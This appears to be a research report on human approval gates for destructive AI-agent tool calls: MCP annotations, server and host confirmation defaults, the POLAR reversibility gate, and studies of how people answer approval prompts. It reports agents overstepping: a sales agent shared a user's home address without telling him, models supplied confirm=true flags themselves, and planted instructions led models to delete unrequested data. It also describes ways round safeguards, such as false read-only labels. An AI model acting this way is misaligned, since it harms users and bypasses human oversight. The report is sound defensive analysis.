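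Yu and colleagues' own gate checks for a path from a private source to an outgoing message, using shared identifiers and exact copies of text. In their constructed test cases, it stopped every leak without blocking harmless work. When they removed both the identifiers and the exact text, it stopped no more leaks than having no gate. Information-flow control can therefore close this gap when software can follow the data, but only partly when the model rewrites it.

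### What happened and what the agent's software observed

All the classes so far assume that the host can determine whether a call took effect, but over a network this is not always possible. A payment service can receive a request, transfer the money and lose its connection before replying. The agent's software then receives no answer, just as it would if the request had never reached the service.

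Trofimov and Novikov's effect-history model keeps these two things apart. A history in the model contains:

- **Attempts.** An attempt is one try at an intended operation, such as paying a certain invoice. A retry is a second attempt at the same operation.
- **Effects.** An effect is a change in the outside world, such as money leaving an account. It either happened or it didn't.
- **Observations.** The agent's software records each attempt as confirmed, failed or unknown. "Unknown" describes the software's knowledge and not the world.
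- **Resolutions.** The larger task, called a workflow, ends when the software commits it or abandons it.

The history also records compensating actions, dependencies between effects, and outsiders' responses. An effect survives if nothing later neutralised it. An execution is safe if the surviving effects fit the way the workflow ended. For instance, if the agent abandons a trip, no booking should remain.

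This test differs from checking whether each call succeeded. In the €1,500 trip, both bookings succeed, and so does the hotel cancellation when the agent's software abandons the trip. But the flight is non-refundable, so the user ends up with a €900 ticket and no trip.

### Five properties that don't form one scale

The model describes each operation by five properties. An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same result as doing it once, and invertible if another operation can undo it. Timing covers when the effect becomes visible outside and whether the caller can hold it back until then. A deterministic operation produces the same effect every time. Two operations commute if their order makes no difference.

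Irreversibility corresponds mainly to invertibility, one of the five properties, so a classification based on it leaves out most of what the other four describe. Trofimov and Novikov argue that the five can't be reduced to one scale from reversible to irreversible, and they compare adding to a number with deleting as an example. The table below applies their example to a shop and adds two more calls for comparison.

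| Call | Same result if repeated? | Can another call undo it? | Does order matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 to the stock count | No | Yes, by subtracting 1 | Not among additions |
| Set the stock count to 12 | Yes | Only if somebody saved the old count | Yes, with any other change to the count |
| Delete order 17 | Yes | Only if somebody saved the order | Yes, with a call that creates order 17 |
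| Email a quotation | No | No | Yes, with an email that changes the price |

An action's effect can depend on whether it is repeated and on which agent acts first. If the stock count is 10 and a lost reply leads an agent to add 1 twice, the count becomes 12 instead of 11. Deleting order 17 twice has the same effect as deleting it once. If two agents work at the same time and one adds 1 to the original count of 10 while the other adds 2, the count becomes 13 whichever goes first. If one agent deletes order 17 while the other creates it, the order exists afterwards only if the deletion came first.

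Deletion is therefore safer than addition when replies get lost, but less safe when several agents share the data. Any single ranking of the two would be wrong in one of these settings. The table also shows that setting a value behaves like deleting a row in all three respects, which supports grading an overwrite as a removal.

Commutativity is hard to classify because it is a property of a pair of operations. Deleting order 17 and deleting order 18 commute, but deleting and creating order 17 don't, so a delete tool can't be labelled as commutative or not by itself. Commutativity can also depend on the current state. Two withdrawals of €60 commute if the account holds €200. If it holds €100 and can't go below zero, the first withdrawal succeeds and the second fails, whichever order they come in.

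Determinism matters most for tools that use a language model. If an agent asks such a tool to write and send a reply to a customer, gets no confirmation and tries again, the customer may receive two contradictory replies.

### An invoice paid twice

Suppose an agent has to pay a supplier's invoice for €500.

1. The agent's software sends the payment request.
2. The payment service transfers the €500.
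3. The connection fails before the confirmation arrives, so the software records the outcome as unknown.
4. The software sends the request again.
5. The payment service transfers another €500.

Each call was correct by itself, and a person who had approved the first would probably approve the second if it were described as a retry. Labeling the tool as unsafe to repeat would help somewhat, because the software could then stop and ask a person, but that person may not know whether the first payment went through either. If the agent had a €500 limit for the task, counting every attempted payment toward it could stop the second payment, but it would also stop a necessary retry if the first request had never arrived.

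To avoid paying twice when it retries a payment, the software can send the same identifier with every attempt. The payment service then matches the second request to the first and returns the original result without transferring more money. The tool itself must be changed to support this, and a label can at most indicate to the agent's software that it does. The standard labels in the Model Context Protocol include one for tools that are safe to repeat, but that label doesn't supply the identifier.

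### A refund for a payment that never happened

The opposite reaction to a lost reply can be just as costly. In this case, the agent has to charge a customer €80.

1. The agent's software requests the charge.
2. The request never reaches the payment service, so the customer pays nothing.
3. The software waits, receives no reply and records the outcome as unknown.
4. To be safe, it cancels the order and sends the customer an €80 refund.
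5. The refund goes through, and the shop has given away €80.

A classifier would probably rate the refund leniently, because it is the compensating action that made the charge acceptable. Trofimov and Novikov count the refund as an error at the moment the software sends it without knowing whether the charge went through, even if it later turns out that the charge did.

A refund tool can avoid refunding a charge that never went through by checking for the original charge before paying. Giving the agent a way to look up the charge's status would also work. In a traditional database, the systems involved in an uncertain transaction contact each other later to settle the outcome. Outside tools aren't required to do this, so the outcome can stay unknown indefinitely unless the tool's supplier provides a way to check it.

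The only other way for the agent's software to finish the order is to assume that the charge succeeded and ship the goods, which may not have been paid for. If it keeps waiting instead, the order is never settled. No classification can solve this, because the right choice depends on whether the charge succeeded, and the software can't determine that.

### Five more anomalies

Trofimov and Novikov list eight such failures, which they call anomalies. The table lists five of them, including shipping unpaid goods.

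| Anomaly | Example | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing effect | The software assumes that a charge succeeded and ships the goods unpaid | A reliable way to look up the charge |
| Leftover effect | The agent abandons a trip, but the flight is non-refundable | Price quotes or temporary holds before buying |
| Premature effect | A job offer goes out before the approval, and the manager then refuses | Holding the letter until the decision |
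| Contaminated effect | One part of a task sends invitations that name a room, and another part then cancels the room | Tracking what depends on the booking, and delaying the invitations until it is final |
| Conflicting effects | Two coding agents publish incompatible changes to the same version of a file | A program that puts the changes in order |

An added field could help with some of these effects. If a tool's supplier uses it to declare that the tool offers quotes or holds, the agent's software can use them. For the trip, the software could have added up the two quotes before buying anything. The contaminated and conflicting effects involve relationships between calls, so labels on individual tools can't describe them fully.

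Even with good tools, a task that needs two irreversible effects from different suppliers can fail halfway. Suppose the flight and the hotel are both non-refundable, and the agent's software crashes after buying only one. The agent may then be unable to complete the trip or cancel it. To prevent this, both suppliers must reserve first and confirm only when the other is ready, and the agent can't make them do this.

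Trofimov and Novikov leave formal proofs for later work. Their model excludes several common failures, including an agent that books the wrong city, a breach of security rules, and a tool whose supplier has wrongly declared it reversible. They found no existing system that prevents all eight anomalies on their list. RAC, which runs a declared undo for each step, addresses leftover effects but none of the three failures caused by a lost reply.

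### A withdrawn offer

The eighth anomaly involves somebody outside the agent's control.

1. An agent emails a supplier an offer to buy 1,000 keyboards.
2. The supplier reads it and orders the parts.
3. The agent's user changes the plan, and the agent withdraws the offer.
4. The supplier accepts the withdrawal, so the offer no longer stands.
5. The supplier still has the parts and has to pay for them.

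The agent's records would show a complete recovery, with one offer sent and one withdrawn. They would not include the supplier's purchase, and no compensating action the agent declared in advance could reverse it. The user could pay for the parts, but only after learning that the supplier had bought them.

Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, let Muse sell a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Sataua reports that the agent agreed a deal and gave the buyer Robb's home address without telling Robb. The buyer turned up late at night, and the agent sent a message from Robb's account saying that he was there. Deleting the message with the address would have removed it from the conversation, but the buyer would still have known where Robb lived.

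Once an outsider has acted, no label, total or undo can change the result, so the only reliable control is to decide beforehand who may see a message and when. A field that marks a call as visible to outsiders can trigger that decision, and a short delay before sending lets the user cancel before anyone reads the message. Neither predicts how the recipient will respond, and in a negotiation the agent can find that out only by sending the offer.

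## Whether a person is asked before a destructive call runs

Labels for deletion, disclosure or spending help only if suppliers attach them and hosts act on them. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has had a small set of behaviour labels, called annotations, since March 2025. In 2026, several researchers measured how suppliers use these labels and how often a destructive call can run without anyone's approval.

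### The four labels

Each label applies to a whole tool and is either true or false. In March 2026, Model Context Protocol's maintainers published an account of the labels, with suggestions for how a host could use each one.

| Label | What "true" means | Default if missing | What a host could do when it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False | Skip the confirmation |
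| `destructiveHint` | The tool may delete or overwrite, as well as add | True | Show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside systems, such as websites | True | Treat the output as possibly untrustworthy |

All four labels are optional, and each defaults to its riskiest value. A host that follows these defaults has to treat an unlabelled weather lookup as a tool that might delete data.

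A malicious server could also label a tool read-only even though the tool deletes the user's files. The Model Context Protocol specification therefore requires hosts to treat labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

The labels' designers disagreed about whether untrusted labels were useful. According to the maintainers' account, MCP's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked what a host could do with a label it knew it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer, who proposed the labels, thought hosts should ignore all labels from untrusted servers. The final version lets each host decide how much weight to give them. The rule in the Java toolkit's documentation, Model Context Protocol's *Record Class McpSchema.ToolAnnotations*, is closer to Hosmer's view: hosts should never base decisions about tool use on labels from untrusted servers.

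A false label is mainly dangerous when it relaxes control. If a host relies on labels from an untrusted server, a tool falsely labeled read-only may run without a prompt that mattered, while one falsely labeled destructive causes at worst an unnecessary prompt. The maintainers write that, in practice, most hosts treat installing a server as a sign of trust and make no further distinction. Someone who installs an unfamiliar server may therefore unknowingly make the host rely on that server's labels.

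Every use that Dumbris (2026) describes in *MCP Tool Annotations* relies on the read-only label. Claude Code runs read-only tools in parallel, ChatGPT's developer mode marks each tool "READ" or "WRITE", and Copilot in VS Code skips the confirmation for read-only tools. The article also promotes a product that enforces rules based on labels.

### What the labels leave out

Suppose one tool moves a file to a trash folder, where it stays for thirty days, and another erases it permanently. Their suppliers could reasonably label both as destructive, safe to repeat and confined to the local machine. A host that relied only on these labels would treat the tools alike, although the tier table assigns "run and notify" to the first and "ask" to the second.

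Waghmare and Sufi point out that the labels don't specify what action would undo a call, who is authorized to take it, what it would cost or how long it stays possible. For example, a hotel might let guests cancel a booking for €20 until 6 p.m. the day before. The labels can't include the fee or the deadline, so the host application can't use them to distinguish this booking from a non-refundable one.

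The labels are also coarser than the three SQL commands. Separate tools for DELETE, TRUNCATE and DROP would all get the same `destructiveHint: true`.

A supplier can put more detail in the tool's description or in `_meta`, a field for custom data. A company that runs both the server and the host could use `_meta` to record a recovery window, but hosts from other companies wouldn't be built to look for it.

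### Proposals for a reversibility label

Dumbris reports that a new label, `reversibleHint`, was suggested in a March 2026 discussion on MCP's proposal site. It would separate tools that move things to the trash from tools that delete them permanently. Dumbris notes that a tool could be both destructive and reversible.

The label doesn't appear to have become a formal proposal of its own. The maintainers' account from the same month lists five open proposals, and none has reversibility in its title. They cover trust, sensitive data, secrets, unsafe output and a broader set of labels for governance. In April, Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* set up a group to consider such proposals together. The charter lists four, all drafts, and none names reversibility either. The group can only make recommendations. Under Model Context Protocol's release schedule, a reversibility label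 would have to be final by about mid-January 2027 to be in the next version of the standard, due on 30 March.

The maintainers also published questions for judging new labels. They ask what a host would do differently because of the label. A reversibility label would be useful here, because the host could let a restorable deletion run and notify the user. They also ask whether the label is a hint or a contract. A hint should stay useful even if some servers get it wrong, and anything that has to be true belongs in a part of the system that can enforce it. Reversibility is harder to justify as a hint, because one false "reversible" label could let a permanent deletion run without approval.

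A fixed label would sometimes be wrong even if the supplier were honest. For example, a soft reset fully undoes some of a Git tool's commits but not others.

One of the four drafts might help with this. Sam Morrow of GitHub, writing as SamMorrowDrums (2025) in *SEP*, first called the idea "Dynamic Tool Annotations" and later "Tool Resolution". Morrow's example is that GitHub's server can attach only one permission requirement to a tool, so to cover private projects it has to request access to everything, even when the user wants only public ones. The same limit applies to recovery information. If a server could describe a particular call before running it, it could report that one storage bucket keeps old versions and another doesn't.

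### How suppliers use the labels

Trofimov and Novikov counted labels across the official MCP registry, a public directory of servers. In July 2026 they requested the tool lists from all 9,234 servers with a remote address, without calling any tools. More than half returned at least one tool, for a total of 98,291.

Of the tools, 74.0% had at least one label and 61.7% had all four, but these shares largely reflect one publisher, Pipeworx, which supplied 45.0% of the tools and gave every one all four labels. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, found far fewer labels in a different sample. Afsar drew 400 servers at random from those that users install and run on their own machines, and tried to start each one once, without repairs or passwords, but only 195 started.

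| | Census of remote servers | The same, without Pipeworx | Random draw of local servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers that listed tools | 4,838 | 3,564 | 194 |
| Tools | 98,291 | 54,064 | 2,766 |
| Tools with no labels | 26.0% | 47.2% | 58.8% |

Pipeworx accounts for most of the gap between the census and the random draw. The remaining 12 points could come from real differences between remote and local servers, but chance may also explain much of them. Every server in Afsar's sample labelled either all of its tools or none, so a few large servers could change the result. One had 300 tools, and if its supplier had made the opposite choice, the share of unlabelled tools would have moved by almost 11 points.

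Labelling looks more common when the sample consists of well-known servers. When Afsar applied the same method to a hand-picked set of reference and popular servers, 41.5% of the tools had no labels.

In the census, 65.8% of tools had a value for `destructiveHint`, but most of these were also labelled read-only, which makes that value meaningless. Only 12.9% of tools had a `destructiveHint` value that applied, and only 3.1% were labelled destructive. Excluding Pipeworx barely changes the 3.1% figure.

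### Labels compared with recovery classes

Waghmare and Sufi tested how well the labels could stand in for their recovery classes. They assigned tools labeled read-only to R0 (no effect) and any other tool that deals with outside systems to R4 (irreversible). Of the remaining tools, they assigned destructive ones to R3 (hard to recover) and non-destructive ones to R1 (restorable). No combination of labels gives R2, because none of them describes compensation.

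They could compare the translated class with their own draft class for 481 tools. The two matched for 363 and differed for 118. For 85 of those 118, the labels implied a harder recovery than the draft class did, and for 33 an easier one.

Most of the agreement comes from tools that only read. The labels gave the expected class for 280 of the 303 tools that Waghmare and Sufi had rated as having no effect, but for only 83 of the other 178, which are the tools for which a host most needs the information.

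For 61 tools, whether the host asks a person would depend on whether it uses the labels or the draft classes. With the labels, it would ask before running 41 tools that it would run without asking under the draft classes. For the other 20, it would ask only under the draft classes. Ten of these 20 had a read-only label even though Waghmare and Sufi had rated them irreversible.

The labels may not have been wrong in all 118 cases, because the recovery classes are also drafts and their reviewer often disagreed with them. The lack of an R2 label doesn't depend on those judgments, though. Even if suppliers apply the four labels carefully, a host can't determine from them that a refund is available.

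### What servers do before a destructive call

Instead of relying on labels, a server can send the host a question to relay to the user. MCP calls this elicitation, and it works only if the host supports it.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, read the source code of both servers and hosts to find out when a person has to approve a destructive call. They took the 200 most popular code repositories from the official registry and another 800 chosen at random. A program searched them for tools that looked destructive, for example because of a verb in the name or a warning in the description. The researchers sampled 366 of these tools, and two AI models from different companies independently judged whether each was destructive and what confirmation its server required. After a third model settled disagreements, 269 tools were judged destructive.

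Their definition of "destructive" covers tools that can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands.

Two people checked 60 of the tools without seeing the models' answers. They agreed with the models about the type of confirmation for 58. They were sure whether 56 of the tools were destructive, and disagreed with the models on five of those. In each case the models had counted something reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project, as destructive.

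The search program missed many tools, so the researchers also listed every tool in 40 of the repositories. They found 319 destructive tools among 1,519, and the program had failed to flag 83% of them. They corrected their estimates for this:

| What the server does by default | Estimated share of destructive tools |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% |
| Attaches a destructive label but never asks | 20% |
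| Accepts a confirmation that the model can supply | 8.9% |
| Asks through the host, but runs anyway if the host can't relay the question | 0.2% |
| Refuses unless a person has answered | 0.5% |

An estimated 90% of destructive tools therefore have no server-side confirmation, with a 95% interval of 82% to 95%. The split between the first two rows is much less certain. The share with neither a label nor a confirmation could be from 43% to 88%, because a few repositories with many tools strongly influence it.

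These results also suggest that far more tools are destructive than the 3.1% labelled that way in the census. About a fifth of the tools in the 40 repositories were destructive. The two studies covered different servers and used different definitions, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a gap this large is probably due to missing labels.

### Why a flag set by the model is not a human check

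Some tools won't delete anything unless the call includes an argument such as `confirm=true`. The model writes the arguments, so it can add the flag without asking the user, even if the developer expected it to ask first. The server has no way to check whether a person agreed.

Yao and colleagues tested this with a small server that held a list of notes. They asked agents built on five different hosts to delete a note titled "old draft". In every case the model supplied the flag and the note was deleted without asking the user for confirmation. In a larger set of runs, one model included the flag in its first call in 135 of 160 runs, before the server had asked for confirmation. The user had requested that deletion, so nothing went wrong, but the flag would not have stopped the model if it had misread the request. In other tests, instructions planted in a tool's output led several low-cost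 models to delete things the user hadn't asked them to delete.

Such flags can still be useful for having the model check its own work. A server can answer the first call with a preview, so the model can detect that it is about to delete 5,000 orders instead of three.

Even servers that request a person's confirmation often let a destructive call run without it. Yao and colleagues found 168 tools that request confirmation by default before a destructive action. When the host couldn't relay the request, 100 of them accepted a flag from the model instead, 30 ran without any confirmation, and 38 refused.

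### What hosts do before a destructive call

Since most servers don't ask, the decision usually falls to the host. Yao and colleagues examined 41 popular open-source hosts. Of these, 25 are finished applications, such as coding assistants and chat programs, and 16 are software development kits (SDKs), which programmers use to build their own agents. They had an AI coding agent trace an ordinary MCP tool call through each host's code, using the default settings. A second agent from another company repeated this for 20 of the hosts and reached the same conclusion as the first every time.

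| Default for an ordinary tool call | Applications | SDKs |
|---|---|---|
| A person has to approve | 7 | 0 |
| The host decides from the labels | 1 | 0 |
| An AI classifier decides | 1 | 0 |
| No approval step | 16 | 16 |

Of the 41 hosts, 32 have no approval step by default, including Cline, LibreChat and n8n. VS Code, Gemini CLI and Zed are among those that prompt. Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, is the only host that uses the labels to decide whether to prompt. Except in Codex CLI and the host with the classifier, labelling a tool destructive made no difference to whether the host prompted.

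The researchers also ran seven of the hosts, and the approval behaviour matched their reading of the code each time. Codex CLI and another coding agent, Crush, showed a dialog before the deletion, and cancelling the dialog kept the note.

An earlier survey, which Yao and colleagues cite, found an approval step in 37.2% of MCP applications on GitHub. Here, nine of the 25 applications (36%) have one, if the classifier counts as an approval step.

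### Combining servers and hosts

A call needs only one working check, so weak defaults in either the host or the server could be harmless if the other made up for them. To test this, Yao and colleagues paired each of the 269 destructive tools with each host. If the host prompts for that tool, a person has to approve the call. Otherwise, a person is asked only if the server requests confirmation and the host can relay the request.

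Nothing requires a person's approval in 60.7% of the pairs with applications, or in 74.9% of pairs when the SDKs are included. For applications, the host's own prompt covers 31.9% of pairs. The servers' questions cover only 2.9%, so the unapproved share is close to the 64% of applications that have no approval step.

That makes the result sensitive to which applications the researchers chose. When they added seven closed-source products, including Claude Code and Cursor, the unapproved share fell to 47.5%, though they had to rely on documentation for these. Each application also counts equally, however many people use it. The percentages describe combinations of software under default settings, so the share of real destructive calls that run unapproved could be quite different.

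### Why each side leaves the question to the other

Yao and colleagues describe a database server whose tool for dropping a database asks the user to confirm, but goes ahead if the host can't relay the question. Cline and the OpenAI Agents SDK neither relay such questions nor prompt before tool calls by default. With either host, the tool drops the database without asking the user, even though the server's author wrote a confirmation step.

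Some server developers deliberately leave approval to the host. A server that controls the mapping program QGIS skips its own confirmation because, according to its instructions, "MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves". That assumption is reasonable for VS Code but wrong for LibreChat. The server can't detect whether the host has asked the user, because MCP gives the host no way to declare it.

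SDK developers leave the decision to whoever builds the application. This makes some sense, since an SDK may run inside a program with no screen to show a prompt. Twelve of the 16 SDKs offer an approval option or a point where a programmer can add one, but someone has to switch it on. The specification only recommends a prompt and doesn't state whether a server should proceed or refuse when it can't reach the user.

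If a server asks for approval before every destructive call, users of hosts that already prompt may have to approve the same call twice. If it refuses whenever it can't ask, it will also refuse calls that the user has just approved in the host. Yao and colleagues suggest letting hosts declare that they obtain approval, so that a server that can't ask would need to refuse only when the host won't ask either.

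### What better defaults would cost

The researchers also calculated what would happen if one side changed its defaults. The table gives their results for the 25 applications. The last column shows how often the user would be asked about tools that the search program flagged but the models judged not destructive.

| Change | Destructive pairs with no approval | Destructive pairs refused | Prompts for flagged tools that aren't destructive |
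|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host relays servers' questions | 56.7% | 0% | 35.2% |
| Every host prompts unless a label marks the tool as safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool refuses unless a person answers the server | 0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Relaying servers' questions to the user would achieve little because so few servers ask any. Making servers refuse would stop every unapproved call, but it would also make most of the tools unusable, including on hosts that show their own prompt but can't relay a server's question.

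Prompting by default works much better. A tool then runs without a prompt only if its supplier has labelled it read-only or non-destructive, which fits MCP's rule that an unlabelled tool counts as destructive. The remaining 5.4% are tools that have one of those labels but that the models classified as destructive. That figure is probably too low because it omits the destructive tools that the search program missed. Including them raises the share to at least 10.6% across all 41 hosts. A host could catch some of these tools by exempting only those labelled read-only, but it would then prompt more often.

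The drawback is that unnecessary prompts rise from 32.5% to 82.6%, and people who see many prompts may stop reading them. The true burden could be even higher, because the search program ignored most tools with names beginning in "get" or "list". The percentage therefore leaves out ordinary lookups, yet an unlabelled weather lookup would also trigger a prompt under this rule.

Suppliers could remove many of these prompts by labelling their read-only tools, without reducing safety if the labels are accurate. They have little reason to do so because most of the hosts in the study ignore the labels. According to Dumbris, hosts in turn have little reason to build features around labels that most servers don't supply.

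## What reversibility gates catch and what they cost

Prompting by default would ask a person to approve many more calls. This would prevent losses only if asking about the higher-ranked calls improves the outcome, which is the fourth premise behind the SQL ranking. A prompt doesn't prevent a loss if the person approves a call they should have rejected, and a gate that refuses calls outright may stop work the user wanted.

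### A gate that searches for an undo

*POLAR*, published in October 2026, describes a gate that looks for a way to undo a call before letting it run. Somebody first has to write a table of the available tools by hand. For each tool that changes something, the table records how the change could be reversed and a weight w, from 0 to 1, for the author's confidence in that entry. The gate turns each entry into a score:

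| What the table records | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Another tool reverses the change exactly | Switch a setting on | w |
| The change is reversible while a condition holds | Change the bags on a booking | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Another call compensates, with a loss L | Change a flight and pay the price difference | w × (1 − L) |
| The call uses up something irreplaceable | Spend a single-use certificate | 0 |
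| The call has an effect outside the system | Email a certificate | 0 |

When an agent proposes several calls at once, the gate works backwards from the last one, looking up an undo for each call and checking any conditions against the current data. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. The gate refuses the sequence if that score is below 0.80 or if any step has no undo.

Suppose an airline's agent proposes to add a bag to a booking and then move the passenger to a later flight. With weights invented for this example, the gate would calculate:

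- **Bag.** The condition for removing the bag again holds, and w is 0.99, so this step scores 0.99.
- **Flight.** Moving the passenger back would cost a price difference, which the table's author has rated as a loss of 0.10. With w at 0.95, the step scores 0.95 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.855.

The undo sequence is to move the passenger back and then remove the bag. Its score is the lower of the two steps' scores, 0.855, so the gate allows both calls. If the author had rated the loss at 0.20, the flight step would score 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76 and the gate would block them. If the agent also planned to email the passenger a certificate, the score would be 0, however easy the other steps were to undo.

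Multiplying confidence by loss mixes two different things, so a score of 0.76 could mean a reliable undo that loses 24% or a perfect undo that the author doubts. Scoring a sequence by its weakest step also ignores losses that add up. Ten flight changes that each score 0.855 still score 0.855 together, although reversing them would cost ten price differences. The program adds up losses only to choose between possible undo sequences. It also never runs the undo, so a high score depends on the table being right.

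### Effect on customer-service tasks

The researchers tested the gate on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations. Six models each attempted 50 tasks three times in each of three domains, with and without the gate. A run earns a reward for completing the task correctly. Each table cell gives the mean reward without the gate, then with it.

| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
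|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.351 → 0.462 | 0.213 → 0.113 | 0.030 → 0.068 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.291 → 0.473 | 0.047 → 0.076 | 0.009 → 0.062 |
| Nemotron 9B | 0.277 → 0.387 | 0.168 → 0.135 | 0.133 → 0.081 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.370 → 0.478 | 0.101 → 0.076 | 0.012 → 0.011 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.527 → 0.453 | 0.455 → 0.213 | 0.093 → 0.113 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.660 → 0.541 | 0.383 → 0.173 | 0.327 → 0.267 |

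The reward rose in 8 of the 18 combinations, and the largest gains came from the four weaker models on airline tasks. The two models that did best without the gate mostly did worse with it. The largest drop was 0.242, more than half the reward, for GPT-OSS 120B on retail tasks. Some of the smaller changes may be due to chance. Among matching runs that finished without errors, the 95% interval excluded zero for four gains and four drops.

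The retail losses probably come from the gate refusing what customers had asked for. It most often blocked returns, exchanges and cancellations, because the table lists them as having outside effects. The agent can't reverse a return, but that doesn't matter to a customer who wants one.

Even the airline gains may have little to do with the search for an undo. In one test, the researchers removed every entry from the table except exact inverses. The airline table has none, so the gate refused nearly every change. Qwen3-8B's reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 in a separate run with the full table. A rule that refused all changes might have done as well, perhaps because some tasks are completed correctly by leaving the booking unchanged.

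Reward doesn't measure how much harm the gate prevented, and nobody labelled the 1,745 calls it blocked as harmful or harmless. The tested gate refused calls instead of asking about them. The software has a mode that asks the customer, but the records for that mode conflict, so *POLAR* gives no comparison for it.

### Replaying 2,158 recorded runs

Waghmare and Sufi took 2,158 recorded runs of one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and worked out where different rules would have triggered a prompt to a person. Of these runs, 1,112 came from τ²-bench and 1,046 from AgentDojo, which tests agents on office, banking and travel tasks, often with malicious instructions hidden in the material they read.

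The researchers' session-aware gate uses the recovery classes and tracks what the agent has read. Once the agent has read any data, the gate classifies any call that could send data out as R4, unless every destination is on an approved list. The simplest rule used for comparison requires confirmation before every call that writes. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and the researchers could identify the action responsible in 29 of them.

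| Rule | Attack actions that trigger a prompt, out of 29 | Prompts in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only before high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask before every write | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session-aware gate | 29 | 1,904 |
| Session-aware gate, saving a copy first where possible | 29 | 1,903 |
| Session-aware gate, treating web pages as ordinary reads | 18 | 1,891 |

The session-aware gate covered all 29 attack actions, 11 more than the plain write rule, but added nine prompts in the harmless runs. It covered those 11 because it treated a visit to a web page as a possible disclosure, since an agent can leak data through the address it requests. When web pages counted as ordinary reads, the gate covered the same 18 actions as the write rule, with only four fewer prompts.

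Grading deletions more finely therefore did not produce the extra coverage and barely reduced the number of prompts. This may be partly because customer service accounted for 1,112 of the 1,209 harmless runs. An agent that mostly rearranges files might benefit more from the distinction between restorable and permanent changes.

In a simulation, saving a copy of a file before changing it removed only one prompt from the harmless runs. The simulation covered only calls that add text to a file, which made up 59 of the 12,076 recorded calls. Of those 59, 15 met the conditions for exact restoration, and 14 of the 15 were in runs with planted attacks. A file copy also cannot undo a payment or a sent message, which a prompt might have stopped.

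The session-aware gate would have required approval before about 22% of the calls in the harmless runs. Recorded runs can't show how people would have responded to those prompts, or whether the agent would have worked around a refusal.

### How people answer approval prompts

Users approve nearly every prompt. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* puts the approval rate at 93% for its coding agent, and a later Anthropic account from August 2026 puts it at 97%. In *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*, Giri and Raina (2026) report 97.1% for Amazon's coding agent over one week of command-line sessions.

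A high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that people are careless. If 97 of 100 prompts concern harmless commands, a perfectly careful person approves 97. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes but only 3% of its permission requests. But people can reject a plan because they dislike the approach, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well they spot danger.

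Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, who knew only that it was a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session, but about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

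The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no data of their own to lose, so a developer with a live database might look more closely. Anthropic also used the results to promote its own alternative to prompts. Even so, 13.6% is low. If people noticed the attacks in the replay at that rate, the session-aware gate's 29 prompts would stop about four attacks, and the write rule's 18 would stop two or three.

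Developers' own accounts support this. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, so care with code didn't reliably extend to commands. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve without close review (70%) than those who didn't (43%). The sample wasn't representative, and people may misjudge their own habits.

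Code reviewers also seem to relax over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared reviewers' early and late decisions on code that agents submitted to open-source projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while reviewers wrote less in their comments and the typical submission stayed the same size. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period. Reviewing code takes more effort than answering a permission prompt, so this is only indirect evidence about prompts.

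Users often ignored software warnings before AI agents began asking them for approval. Digital Applied's *Should Your AI Agent Ask First or Act First?* (2026) cites a 2013 study by Akhawe and Felt, in which users clicked through 70.2% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections.

Some users turn off the prompts altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and 13.4% of the Kiro sessions started with every tool trusted. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, argues that repeated approval may come from fatigue and pressure to deliver. These settings are therefore poor evidence of considered consent, and a host that learns from past clicks could turn a tired user's habit into a standing permission.

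Prompts might work better if they were more informative. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, and uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of them. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing in the prompt whether the user could recover from the action. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected the agent's changes line by line were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review. Those developers may simply be more careful, but a list of changes gives them something specific to check.

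### Delayed deletion

A delay before permanent deletion lets a person decide whether to reverse the call after it is made, when a mistake is often easier to recognise, so nobody has to judge it in advance. Railway's 48-hour wait and trash folders both work this way.

The length of the delay matters less if people notice quickly. In the reports collected by Zhong and colleagues where the timing was known, 83% of users noticed the harm immediately and 10% noticed later. The remaining cases mostly involved silent theft of passwords or keys. A delay of a day or two would give most of these users time to act. The true share of users who notice in time is probably lower, because people can only report losses they have noticed.

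Delayed deletion doesn't protect against harm that involves no deletion. Overwriting was the most common harmful operation in the reports, at 44%, compared with 39% for deletion and 17% for leaked secrets. If an agent replaced a file's contents with placeholder text, a trash folder for deleted files would not help recover them, but keeping old versions of files would.

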